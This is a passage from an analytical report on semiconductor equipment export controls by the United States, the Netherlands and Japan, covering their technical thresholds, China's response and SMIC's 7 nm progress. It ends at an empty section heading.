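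McGuire's own account supports the case for momentum, even though he had more reason than most to credit the Commission. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) credited the first Trump administration with using equipment controls first, and said that the Biden administration saw their effect and decided to expand them. He was addressing a Republican-led committee during Trump's second term, when praise for Trump's earlier policy was useful. But he gave The Wire China a similar account, in which analysts saw the chokepoint and Trump's officials "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools".

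The failures of earlier controls also pushed the government toward controls on the whole country. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the first controls on Huawei in 2019 did far less damage than officials had promised, because companies could treat goods that never passed through the United States as outside the rules. The direct product rule of 2020 was a response to this problem. *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024) argues that controls on particular Chinese firms were also becoming hard to enforce, since firms could pass goods to one another inside China.

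Still, the rule could be a natural next step without being inevitable. Harrell himself calls the move from targeting individual companies to targeting the whole country an important strategic pivot. The Treasury and Commerce Departments had seen the same precedents as the NSC and drew more cautious conclusions. Without the group from Georgetown and the Commission, the administration might have only tightened the terms for SMIC and added a few more names to the Entity List.

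Allen told The Wire China that Georgetown's CSET and the Commission were the two most influential institutions outside the executive branch in developing the possible policies. Chivvis likewise credits the research of both with showing how hard it would be for China to replace foreign equipment. These judgements make it difficult to dismiss the Commission's influence, but they do not separate its contribution from CSET's. The officials who gave the interviews also had an interest in presenting the rule as the result of long, careful planning.

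The internal strategy paper from the summer of 2021 would be the best evidence if the government released it. A first draft built around allied lithography controls would suggest the Commission's influence, while one that compared Khan's options would suggest Georgetown's. If the paper mainly discussed how Huawei and SMIC had escaped earlier restrictions, that would strengthen the case that the rule came from the momentum of those restrictions. The instructions from the transition would also matter, especially who gave them and whether they referred to the Commission's July 2020 memo. Accounts from Pentagon and State Department officials who supported the controls but had worked for neither the Commission nor Georgetown would help too.

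The most convincing explanation for the equipment controls, on the available evidence, is that people who had worked on the same research brought it with them into government. Trump-era measures supplied the legal tools. The Commission trained or employed two of those people, and it gave the idea the backing of a bipartisan body that members of Congress could cite. The October 2022 rule would probably have looked much the same if the Commission had never published its final report.

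## How far did the Netherlands and Japan align?

After the US rule of October 2022, ASML could still sell immersion scanners to advanced Chinese factories, and Tokyo Electron could still sell them etchers. By September 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments required export licences for ASML's best immersion scanners, Nikon's, and some other machines. This gave the Commission much of what it wanted on lithography. But neither government published a policy of presumptive denial or named China in its rules, and the Dutch at first left out the older immersion models that ASML was still selling.

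### The understanding of January 2023

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on the outline of controls on chipmaking equipment exports in late January 2023 but published nothing. Some officials told CSIS that it was an "understanding" rather than a formal deal, since the governments still had to work out some details. CSIS thought all three were keeping quiet to give China less reason to retaliate.

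People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the understanding covered Washington's two main aims. One was to stop exports of advanced lithography machines to China. The other was to prevent backfilling, in which Dutch or Japanese companies would supply the kinds of machine that American companies no longer could.

Washington worried that backfilling would cost American firms sales and also help foreign rivals compete with them. Before the October 2022 rule, a Dutch or Japanese rival would have had to spend billions of dollars developing the kinds of equipment that American firms dominate, only to win a small and unprofitable share of the market. The rule removed the American firms from China, so a rival could have recovered its costs there without competition and then challenged the Americans everywhere else.

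The Dutch government had security concerns of its own. Allen and Goldston cite an October 2020 Dutch defence ministry memo, which concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States not to export EUV technology, so American pressure and Dutch concern are hard to separate. The Dutch also wanted a narrow rule. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister said the government had drafted its export rule as precisely as possible to avoid needless disruption to chipmaking.

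Japan had been moving towards the Commission's idea of agreements among a few producing countries. In June 2021, three months after the Commission reported, an advisory panel to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) proposed cooperation among the few states that hold a given technology and share policy aims. CISTEC, a private Japanese centre that advises on export controls, reports this in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), an outline of Japan's draft rule, and in its comments on it. Japan also had a lot to lose from export controls, since about half of its chipmaking equipment exports went to China in the first three quarters of 2024.

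In December 2022 the United States put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment on the Entity List, which CSIS thought probably helped to win over the Netherlands and Japan. The listing made foreign parts and expertise harder to get for the one Chinese company that might have replaced ASML and Nikon.

Both allies announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's rule took effect in July and the Dutch rule in September, which gave Chinese chipmakers months to stockpile machines.

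### Japan's 23 items

METI published a draft ordinance on 31 March, took public comments and issued the final version on 23 May. The ordinance added 23 kinds of equipment to Japan's control list. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023) sorts them by production step: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. About ten Japanese companies made them, including Tokyo Electron, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan restricts chipmaking equipment exports as US seeks to contain China*.

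Three of the four lithography items concern EUV: pellicles (thin films that keep dust off the mask), the machines that make them, and machines that coat and develop EUV resist. The Commission had asked for controls on resist processing tools, but CISTEC understood the last item to cover only machines dedicated to EUV resist, and asked METI whether machines that also handle ArF resist would be exempt. If they were, the control would have had little effect on Chinese factories, which had no EUV scanners and used ArF resist for their most advanced chips.

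The fourth lithography item covers immersion scanners, which only Nikon made in Japan.

METI used a list of controlled items instead of copying the American end-use control. CISTEC welcomed this choice in its comments on the draft, because with a list exporters know what they need a licence for and do not have to investigate their customers. It also noted that METI had listed only items that were more or less chokepoints, not everything that could help to make advanced chips. The Commission had called for the same restraint in its test for new controls.

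The drawback of this approach is that a Chinese factory can still buy whatever is not on the list, however advanced its chips. The factory in the earlier example makes 14 nm chips and wants an etcher from Tokyo Electron. Lam Research needs an American licence to sell it any etcher, but Tokyo Electron needs a Japanese one only if the etcher fits one of three technical descriptions. One of these covers etchers that remove silicon-germanium while leaving silicon in place, a step in making gate-all-around transistors. Chipmakers use those transistors at about 3 nm and below, so a 14 nm factory does not need such a machine.

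Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told a House subcommittee that Tokyo Electron could still sell China tools equivalent to the American ones that US rules largely barred. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wanted stricter allied controls. If he is right, Japan's export controls covered only some of the machines that could replace the restricted American ones.

### The Dutch regulation

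The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, signed the Dutch rule on 23 June 2023. The government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it a week later as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September. It is much shorter than the Japanese list and covers six kinds of equipment: EUV pellicles, machines for making them, lithography scanners, two kinds of deposition machine, and machines for epitaxy, which grows a crystalline layer on the wafer. It also covers specially designed parts and accessories, and the software and technical information needed to develop, make or use the machines.

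Exporters must tell Dutch customs where the equipment will end up and who will use it. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of the intended use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw one for reasons of foreign or security policy.

The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year afterwards. The rule applies to every destination outside the European Union, so ASML also needs a licence to ship a listed scanner to Taiwan or South Korea. The figures therefore don't show how many Chinese orders the ministry expected.

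### How one number brought immersion machines under control

The Wassenaar list did not cover immersion machines because it calculates resolution as K × wavelength / numerical aperture, with K set at 0.35, which puts even the best of them above the 45 nm limit. The Dutch regulation keeps the formula and the limit but lowers K to 0.25, the physical minimum. *Unveiling the Restrictions of Japan's Semiconductor Ban*, a page from the equipment vendor DiskMFR, gives the same K and limit for Japan's new item, although it puts the terms of the formula in the wrong order.

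The effect is easiest to see by working out the result for typical machines with each value:

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Result with K = 0.35 | Result with K = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArF, dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| ArF immersion, 2005 model | 193 nm | 1.20 | 56 nm | 40 nm |
| ArF immersion, later models | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV, standard model | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |

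With K at 0.35, a 193 nm scanner would need an aperture of 1.50 to reach the Wassenaar limit of 45 nm. Water allows an aperture of no more than about 1.44, so no scanner that uses water could have reached the limit. With K at 0.25, the required aperture drops to 1.07. A dry lens cannot exceed 1, so dry scanners remain uncontrolled, while every immersion scanner in the table is controlled.

The new value therefore separates dry from immersion machines almost perfectly. It also brings the calculated figure much closer to the 38 nm that the best immersion machines achieve in practice.

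Japan kept its older entry as well. CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置* (2026), a guide to the lithography controls in force, reproduces that entry with K still at 0.35. An immersion scanner that is not covered by the older entry can still need a licence under the newer one.

### Why the Dutch also measured alignment

The Dutch regulation has a second condition for controlling scanners that use light of 193 nm or longer, such as ASML's immersion machines. Besides a minimum resolvable feature size of 45 nm or less, the machine must have a maximum "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nm or less. Overlay is the error in aligning a new pattern with one already on the wafer, and dedicated chuck overlay measures this error when the same lithography system prints both patterns.

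Overlay matters because of multiple patterning. Suppose a factory uses two exposures to print lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps. If the second exposure lands 1.5 nm off, the gaps on either side of each new line measure 18.5 nm and 21.5 nm. If it lands 2.4 nm off, they measure 17.6 nm and 22.4 nm. Uneven gaps can cause short circuits or slow the chip down, and each further exposure adds its own error.

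The measure is a less reliable guide to the other method of multiple patterning, which needs only one exposure for the dense lines, because the spacing of those lines depends mostly on the thickness of the deposited film. Poor overlay is still a handicap, since the factory has to align later layers with the lines.

A limit of 1.50 nm divided ASML's immersion range in two. Its NXT:1980Di, with an overlay of 1.6 nm, escaped by a tenth of a nanometre. Dutch officials closed most of this gap a year later. From 7 September 2024, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) also required licences for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. ASML announced at the time which of its models needed a Dutch licence:

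| Overlay | ASML immersion models | Dutch licence needed since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | 1 September 2023 |
| Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 7 September 2024 |

The United States' October 2023 rule already restricted sales of the two older models to some advanced Chinese factories. ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government for those licences instead of the American one, so for these sales the extension mainly changed which government decided. The ministry expected only nine applications at the start and five a year afterwards.

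Japan's draft ordinance seems to have had no overlay limit. CISTEC asked METI whether the scanner item needed one, with a future international agreement in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* reported that the list covered all immersion machines. If the final ordinance followed the draft, Japan in 2023 came closer than the Netherlands to what the Commission had requested. But ASML had most of the immersion market and Nikon had a small share, so the narrower Dutch controls mattered more to Chinese chipmakers.

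### Later additions

Japan revised its list at almost the same time as the Dutch. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), Japan changed the specifications of seven of the 23 items from 8 September 2024, including the item for immersion scanners. METI said it had considered other countries' latest controls and wanted a level playing field, which suggests that Japan was bringing its limits closer to theirs. Japan also added items, including scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips and technology for designing and making gate-all-around transistors.

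On 1 April 2025 the Dutch list grew again, this time well beyond scanners. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added:

- inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller
- some machines that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm
- several more kinds of deposition and cleaning machine
- software that optimizes the masks for deep ultraviolet lithography
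- equipment that lets a controlled scanner process at least 1% more wafers an hour

The last of these affects machines that Chinese factories already own. If an upgrade makes each of a factory's 100 immersion scanners 5% faster, the factory gains as much capacity as it would from five new ones. The Commission hoped that limits on replacing machines would make China's production decline, but it did not mention upgrades. The software and measuring machines are also useful for multiple patterning, where a factory has to plan and check many exposures that depend on one another.

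Japan's next additions took effect on 28 May 2025, according to METI's slides on that year's amendment. METI's January proposal, released for comment, covered testing and measurement equipment, design software and materials, according to CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025). By April 2026, Japan had added two more lithography entries to its list. One evidently covers some imprint machines, which press a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it with light.

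The European Union then took over part of the Dutch list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less to the list that binds all member states, effective 15 November 2025. Scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm stayed on the Dutch national list, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025).

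The EU's 2025 update changed little for ASML, because Dutch customs converted its existing licences and national authorities still decide on applications. The political change was greater. In a 2023 letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government told parliament that other member states could copy its controls but might not, because so few countries had this equipment. Two years later, the most important of those controls applied across the EU. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the update included items that EU governments supported but the international export control groups could not agree on unanimously. This gave the Commission a way around Russia's veto at Wassenaar, which it had wanted.

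### What the Commission asked for and what it got

The table compares the allied rules with the Commission's request. The last row covers servicing, which the October 2022 rule restricted but the Commission did not ask the allies to restrict.

| Provision | Commission, March 2021 | Netherlands | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion scanners | Those able to make chips at 16 nm and below | Overlay up to 1.50 nm from 2023, up to 2.40 nm from 2024 | Apparently all in the 2023 draft, with limits revised in 2024 |
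| Licensing policy | Presumptive denial | Case by case | Reportedly not presumptive denial |
| Destination | China | All countries outside the EU | All countries, with easier terms for 42 countries and regions |
| Parts | Specialized EUV components | Specially designed parts for listed machines | Parts and accessories for listed machines |
| Servicing | No request | No general limit | No general limit |

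The greatest difference is in licensing policy. In April 2023 Schreinemacher said Dutch officials would assess each application case by case, considering the product, its use, the buyer and the country of destination. Allen and Goldston cite a July 2023 Reuters report that Japanese officials would not apply a presumption of denial.

Actual licensing policy may differ from the published policy, however. CSIS warned in early 2023 that the Dutch could move from case-by-case review to presumptive denial for some applications without announcing it. They had effectively refused to license EUV machine exports since 2019, also without a published policy.

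The Dutch government seems to have restricted newer immersion scanners more tightly than older ones. In January 2024 ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship two of its newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Ball told the subcommittee in November 2025 that the Dutch still let certain Chinese companies buy the older NXT:1980i for making older chips, and heise online's *Lithography systems* also describes the 1980Di as a machine that ASML could continue to sell to China.

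Case-by-case review suits a machine that can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, because officials can consider what the factory makes. But it has the same weakness as the American end-use control, which is that a buyer can move the machine to a more advanced production line after delivery. Ball said that Chinese companies were already doing this with scanners.

Neither ally names China in its controls, but Japan's procedure treats it differently from friendly countries. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that exports to China would need individual permission from METI, while exporters could use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. The industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan had no particular country in mind, but part of Jiji's headline translates roughly as "with exports to China in mind".

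The Commission had listed components only for EUV machines, whereas the Dutch and Japanese rules also cover parts for the immersion scanners on their lists. A Chinese factory can therefore need a Dutch licence to replace a specially designed part in a scanner it bought years ago. But the allies went less far than the Commission on EUV components, many of which come from Germany, so leaving Germany out of the original plan was a mistake. American officials asked Germany in 2024 to stop Zeiss from shipping some optical components to China, and the German government was reluctant. Ball said in November 2025 that American and allied companies could still sell China some EUV subcomponents.

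Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told the Senate in February 2023 that the understanding with the Netherlands and Japan would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China. It also would not restrict named companies, as the Entity List does, or exports that help China build its own toolmaking industry. Allen and Goldston still listed these gaps in March 2025. A Dutch engineer may therefore visit an advanced Chinese factory and repair a scanner, but needs a licence to bring controlled parts or share controlled technical information. The Dutch government thus has considerable power over maintenance even without a rule on services. Allen and Goldston also mention an allegation that it had declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines in China and supply spare parts.

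Wolf compared the allies' controls with the October 2022 rule. They seem closer to the Commission's narrower plan, which did not ask for limits on services, named companies or toolmaking. Much of what Washington later called a lack of alignment came from American rules that went beyond the Commission's proposals.

### What the allies had the power to do

The Commission had wanted Washington to press allies to pass laws that would let them control exports on their own. Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important allies in lithography, did not need new laws. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, first passed in 1949, which allows controls on exports that could obstruct international peace and security. The Netherlands used a 2008 decree together with Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public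 security or human rights.

According to CSIS, ASML expected that the Dutch parliament would have to pass new legislation. CSIS itself expected the government to use Article 4, which covers goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It thought the US rule of October 2022 stressed China's nuclear and missile programmes partly to help the Dutch use that article. Article 9 proved more useful because officials did not have to link any particular sale to a nuclear or missile programme. The Dutch explanatory note mentions weapons of mass destruction but also relies on advanced conventional weapons and on the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies.

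Beyond lists of goods, Allen and Goldston found that the allies had much weaker powers than the United States:

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control an item that is on no international list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
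| Restrict all goods for advanced chip production | Yes | No | No |
| Restrict citizens' work on advanced chips | Yes | No | No |
| Control goods made abroad with national technology | Yes, through the direct product rule | No | No |

The missing powers matter because companies can move production to places where the controls don't apply. In 2019 Japan required individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which the rule did not cover, and legally kept supplying their customers. Production of advanced scanners would be far harder to move than chemical production, but a maker of simpler tools or parts could try the same thing.

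The rows on chip production and citizens' work partly reflect a choice by the Netherlands and Japan. Like the United States, both countries can restrict services connected with weapons of mass destruction, but they did not follow BIS in applying that power to work on advanced Chinese chips. They might have lacked a sound legal basis for doing so, but they did not test the question.

Allen and Goldston distinguish between a country's legal authority, its administrative capacity and its will to act. They conclude that weak authority alone cannot explain why the allies lagged behind. The Netherlands and Japan both had the power to list immersion scanners in October 2022 but took nine months or more to bring a rule into force. Germany showed it could act on its own in July 2024, when it put some wafer inspection and dry etching equipment on its national list, but it did not restrict Zeiss's components.

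Allies therefore had the independent powers the Commission wanted where they were most needed, for listing the machines to control. These powers came mostly from laws older than the Commission's report. The Commission also wanted allied governments to have enough officials to enforce their controls. Independent powers do not guarantee that, and the European Union cannot supply the missing staff because it does not process applications or prosecute violators. A member state may approve every application it receives.

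### China's response

China objected to both allies' plans from the start. Its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper that the restrictions would "not be without consequences" and that China would not just swallow them, though he declined to speculate about countermeasures. When Japan issued its final list in May 2023, China's commerce ministry "firmly opposed" it and called it an abuse of export controls and a serious departure from free trade rules, Deng reported in *Tech war* for the South China Morning Post.

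China made similar protests about later extensions. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that China had warned Japan of retaliation if it tightened its controls further. When METI proposed controlling more items in January 2025, China's commerce ministry accused "certain countries" of abusing export controls to suppress China's chip industry and reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Beijing also responded angrily to the Dutch extension announced that month.

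These protests are harder to connect with specific penalties. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States. Allen and Goldston describe the ban as part of a response to new American chip controls. It did not apply to the Netherlands or Japan, but it showed both governments what China could do to them. A Chinese regulation that took effect that month lets Beijing restrict exports to a particular country and control foreign goods made with Chinese technology.

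Fear of Chinese retaliation seems to have affected the form of the allied rules more than their content. It helps explain why the January 2023 agreement was kept secret, and applying the rules to every country gave Beijing less to object to. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French analyst whom CSIS cites, argued in 2023 that the Dutch should seek EU-wide controls, partly to reduce the risk of retaliation. Despite the warnings, both governments extended their control lists in 2024 and again in 2025.

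## What have the equipment controls achieved?

The Commission expected that, without the restricted machines, China would struggle to make 7 nm or 5 nm chips at scale, and that its production at 16 nm and below would weaken as equipment became harder to repair or replace. It also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead. By late 2026, SMIC was about three generations behind TSMC, a wider gap than the Commission had sought. But SMIC had been selling 7 nm chips since 2022, and Chinese chip production had grown.

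### What SMIC can make

SMIC's most advanced process in 2026 is N+3, the third version of its 7 nm technology. Huawei uses it for the Kirin 9030, a phone processor. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* describes how Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined one of these chips for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They cut through it, imaged the cross-sections with an electron microscope and measured the transistors and wiring. For comparison, they did the same to a cheap phone chip that TSMC had made on N6, an improved version of its own 7 nm process.

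SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million in TSMC's N6 process. TSMC makes N6 with EUV machines, which SMIC doesn't have. The finest wires in SMIC's chip repeat every 32.5 nm, but an immersion scanner can't print a pattern that repeats more closely than about every 80 nm in one exposure. SMIC seems to print a pattern that repeats every 130 nm and then halve the distance twice by multiple patterning. TSMC only has to halve it once for N6. The extra round requires more deposition and etching, and creates more chances for error.

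Chips of similar density can differ in performance. Ahmad and Wagner report that a low-power core in an Apple processor does 20% more work on a standard test than the fastest core in Huawei's chip. It draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Some of the difference comes from Huawei's designs, and some from the newer TSMC processes that Apple uses.

SemiAnalysis sells teardowns like this one and competes with TechInsights, an older firm, but the two agree on the main point. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also found N+3 denser than SMIC's previous process but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Khan's January 2021 judgement that Chinese factories would not get past 7 nm without EUV has therefore held so far.

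The controls may not hold SMIC back much longer. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could match the transistor density of TSMC's 5 nm process if SMIC reduced the spacing on several layers at once and used patterning that halves the spacing twice on more of them. They think this would take longer than SMIC's last advance and leave less margin for error. The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC is already developing a 5 nm process, at a cost 40 to 50% above TSMC's and with yields as low as 20%.

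Those two figures are hard to reconcile if the cost is for a working chip. If it is for a wafer, and if TSMC's yield is 80%, SMIC's cost for each chip that works would be:

1.45 × 80 / 20 = 5.8 times TSMC's

A company with unlimited state support and no other supplier might still pay that price, but it would find it very hard to compete with TSMC's customers if it sold such chips abroad.

### How many advanced chips China makes

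For AI, the number of chips matters as much as the quality of the best one, and estimates of that number vary widely. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected several in 2025. The US government thought Huawei was making no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in China that year. Press reports put the figure at the equivalent of 250,000 of its best model. Another analysis estimated 800,000, falling to about 300,000 in 2026 if China remained short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

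The American Enterprise Institute also uses 800,000, but adds that most of those chips contained dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made before US sanctions stopped the supply. The low estimates cover chips made in China and the high one largely covers chips shipped by Huawei, so they conflict less than they seem to. All of them are small compared with the 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to produce and deploy in the United States in 2025, many of which were also two to four times as powerful.

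The American Enterprise Institute expects much more from the scanners China already has. Chinese buyers took 70%, or about 90, of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, so one running nonstop could expose wafers 2.4 million times a year. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and an immersion scanner has to repeat the dozen or so most demanding ones two to four times. The institute concludes that the 90 scanners could support several million 7 nm wafers a year, and that China's whole stock could almost certainly print the 1.6 million AI dies that Huawei wants in 2026.

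This is an upper limit, because real machines stop for maintenance and factories use many of them for memory and older logic chips. Huawei would need very little of the theoretical capacity to meet its target. If a wafer holds about 80 large AI dies and only 20% of them work, 1.6 million good dies would take 100,000 wafers, a few per cent of the total.

China is short of AI chips, although it should have enough scanners to make plenty of them. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe SMIC's limited 7 nm production as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. The House committee, which wants much stricter controls, acknowledges that SMIC's advanced capacity has grown only a little since 2020. The shortage probably has more to do with low yields, memory and the supply of other machines than with the number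 of scanners in the country.

### How far behind TSMC is that?

TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, at 5 nm in 2020, at 3 nm at the end of 2022 and at 2 nm at the end of 2025. SMIC's distance from it depends on what one counts:

| Measure | SMIC | TSMC | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest process in production | 7 nm class | 2 nm | 3 generations |
| First 7 nm chips | 2022 | 2018 | 4 years |
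| First chips with the density of N6 | Late 2025 | Late 2020 | 5 years |
| 7 nm in volume at good yields | Uncertain even in late 2026 | 2018 | 8 years or more, if SMIC is not there yet |

CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, puts Chinese logic chips three to five years behind TSMC, which agrees with the rows that count first chips. The last row is harder to fill in because SMIC does not publish its yields. American Affairs, a US policy journal, says the yields are often low and inconsistent, and blames pressure from Huawei to push ASML's machines beyond their intended limits. If 7 nm chips made this way are excluded, SMIC's best commercial process is still 14 nm, five generations behind TSMC.

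Either count meets the Commission's two-generation goal, but so did the gap in March 2021, when SMIC made 14 nm chips and TSMC made 5 nm chips. Each company has since advanced two generations, so the gap is still three generations.

Between the two points in that comparison, the gap narrowed considerably while Washington was still debating its controls, then widened after they took effect. SMIC reached 7 nm in 2022, before the October rule, when TSMC's newest process in volume production was 5 nm. Measured by first chips, SMIC was only one generation behind for a few months. Since then, TSMC has moved on to 3 nm and 2 nm, while SMIC has refined its 7 nm process.

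The timing makes the October 2022 rule look more effective than it was, though. SMIC stopped at the point where EUV becomes most useful, and the Dutch had been withholding EUV machines since 2019, so SMIC would probably have found the next step much harder than the last two even without the rule. The rule may have added to the difficulty by cutting off the American deposition and etching machines needed for multiple patterning.

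### China's factories kept buying

The decline that the Commission expected at older nodes has not happened. Chinese factories bought more foreign machines after October 2022 than before.

The best evidence comes from the House committee, which obtained sales data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Together the five have 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. In fiscal year 2024 they sold $38 billion of machines and services to China, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their total sales rose from about a quarter to 39%.

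The committee relied on the companies for the accuracy of its figures, and their fiscal years end at different times. The total is for factories located in China, so it seems to include those owned by South Korean and Taiwanese companies, though state-owned Chinese enterprises accounted for 69% of it.

Immersion scanners show the change most clearly. The committee calculated what share of ASML's lithography machines went to China, by number of machines:

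| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's 2024 sales by value was only 36%, because China cannot buy EUV scanners, the most expensive machines. That share fell to about 16% in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Tighter Dutch rules may be one reason. Chinese chipmakers had also bought well ahead of their needs, and demand for EUV machines elsewhere could have reduced China's share even if its own orders had stayed the same.

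SMIC has profited from its expansion. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that it earned $479 million, almost three times as much as a year earlier. SMIC had 5.4% of the world market for contract chipmaking, just behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

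Little of this is evidence about advanced chips. In the third quarter SMIC's revenue rose again, to $3.19 billion, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed part of the increase to unexpectedly strong demand for AI-related products such as controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips. BCD chips manage electrical power, and factories normally make them on old processes. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article for the state-run Global Times, also reports that Chinese customers accounted for 90.8% of SMIC's sales. Besides advanced chips, an AI data centre needs thousands of these simpler ones, which none of the export controls was meant to stop China from making.

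### Buying before the door closed

The simplest way around the controls was to buy equipment before they took effect. According to the American Enterprise Institute, buyers had two years to stockpile between the October 2022 rule and the Dutch limits on older immersion scanners in September 2024. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines that chipmakers stockpiled before the restrictions, rather than to a breakthrough in Chinese lithography.

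A lithography scanner can run for decades, so one delivered in 2023 gives its owner about as much capacity in 2026 as one bought in 2026. A control that takes effect late can still limit growth in capacity, but it cannot reverse purchases that its announcement encouraged.

The Commission proposed nothing to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling equipment before the controls took effect. Its timetable would have made the problem worse, because it was public and allowed eight months for talks and a report. An agreement that the three governments kept secret until each had a rule ready would have left buyers much less time.

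### Selling to the factory next door

Other purchases were possible because the rules for many machines depended on the buyer. In early 2024 ASML could still sell the older NXT:1980i without a licence to any Chinese factory except certain advanced ones, such as SMIC's 7 nm lines. The House committee found that Chinese orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero after the Dutch restricted them, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Buyers said they wanted these machines for older kinds of chip, which was probably true for many of them, but the NXT:1980i can also make 7 nm chips.

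The same data show how a numerical limit shifts demand to equipment just outside it. The Dutch have since extended their alignment limit to cover the NXT:1980i, which gives toolmakers a reason to offer Chinese factories a scanner whose alignment is just inaccurate enough to fall outside the new limit.

Lam Research's sales followed a similar pattern. From 2023 to 2024, its sales to Chinese companies already on one of three American lists of restricted companies fell by about $900 million. Its sales to companies that the United States had not yet listed, but would by February 2025, rose by about $2 billion. Several of the latter belonged to a network of factories linked to Huawei. The committee does not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law.

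Chipmakers can pass on knowledge as well as machines. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its two newest 7 nm processes to Hua Hong, another chipmaker. A rule aimed at SMIC's factories will do little to limit the chips that Hua Hong makes with those processes.

Washington also approved many sales to SMIC itself. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110, refused 22, and had either returned or not yet decided the rest. Another toolmaker applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and refused 5. The approved sales were probably for making older types of chips, and the terms of SMIC's 2020 listing allowed officials to consider such sales case by case.

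The Commission's plan would have done better here because it covered all of China. If officials had counted the NXT:1980i scanner as high-end, a buyer could not have obtained one by promising to make 28 nm chips.

### Keeping old machines running

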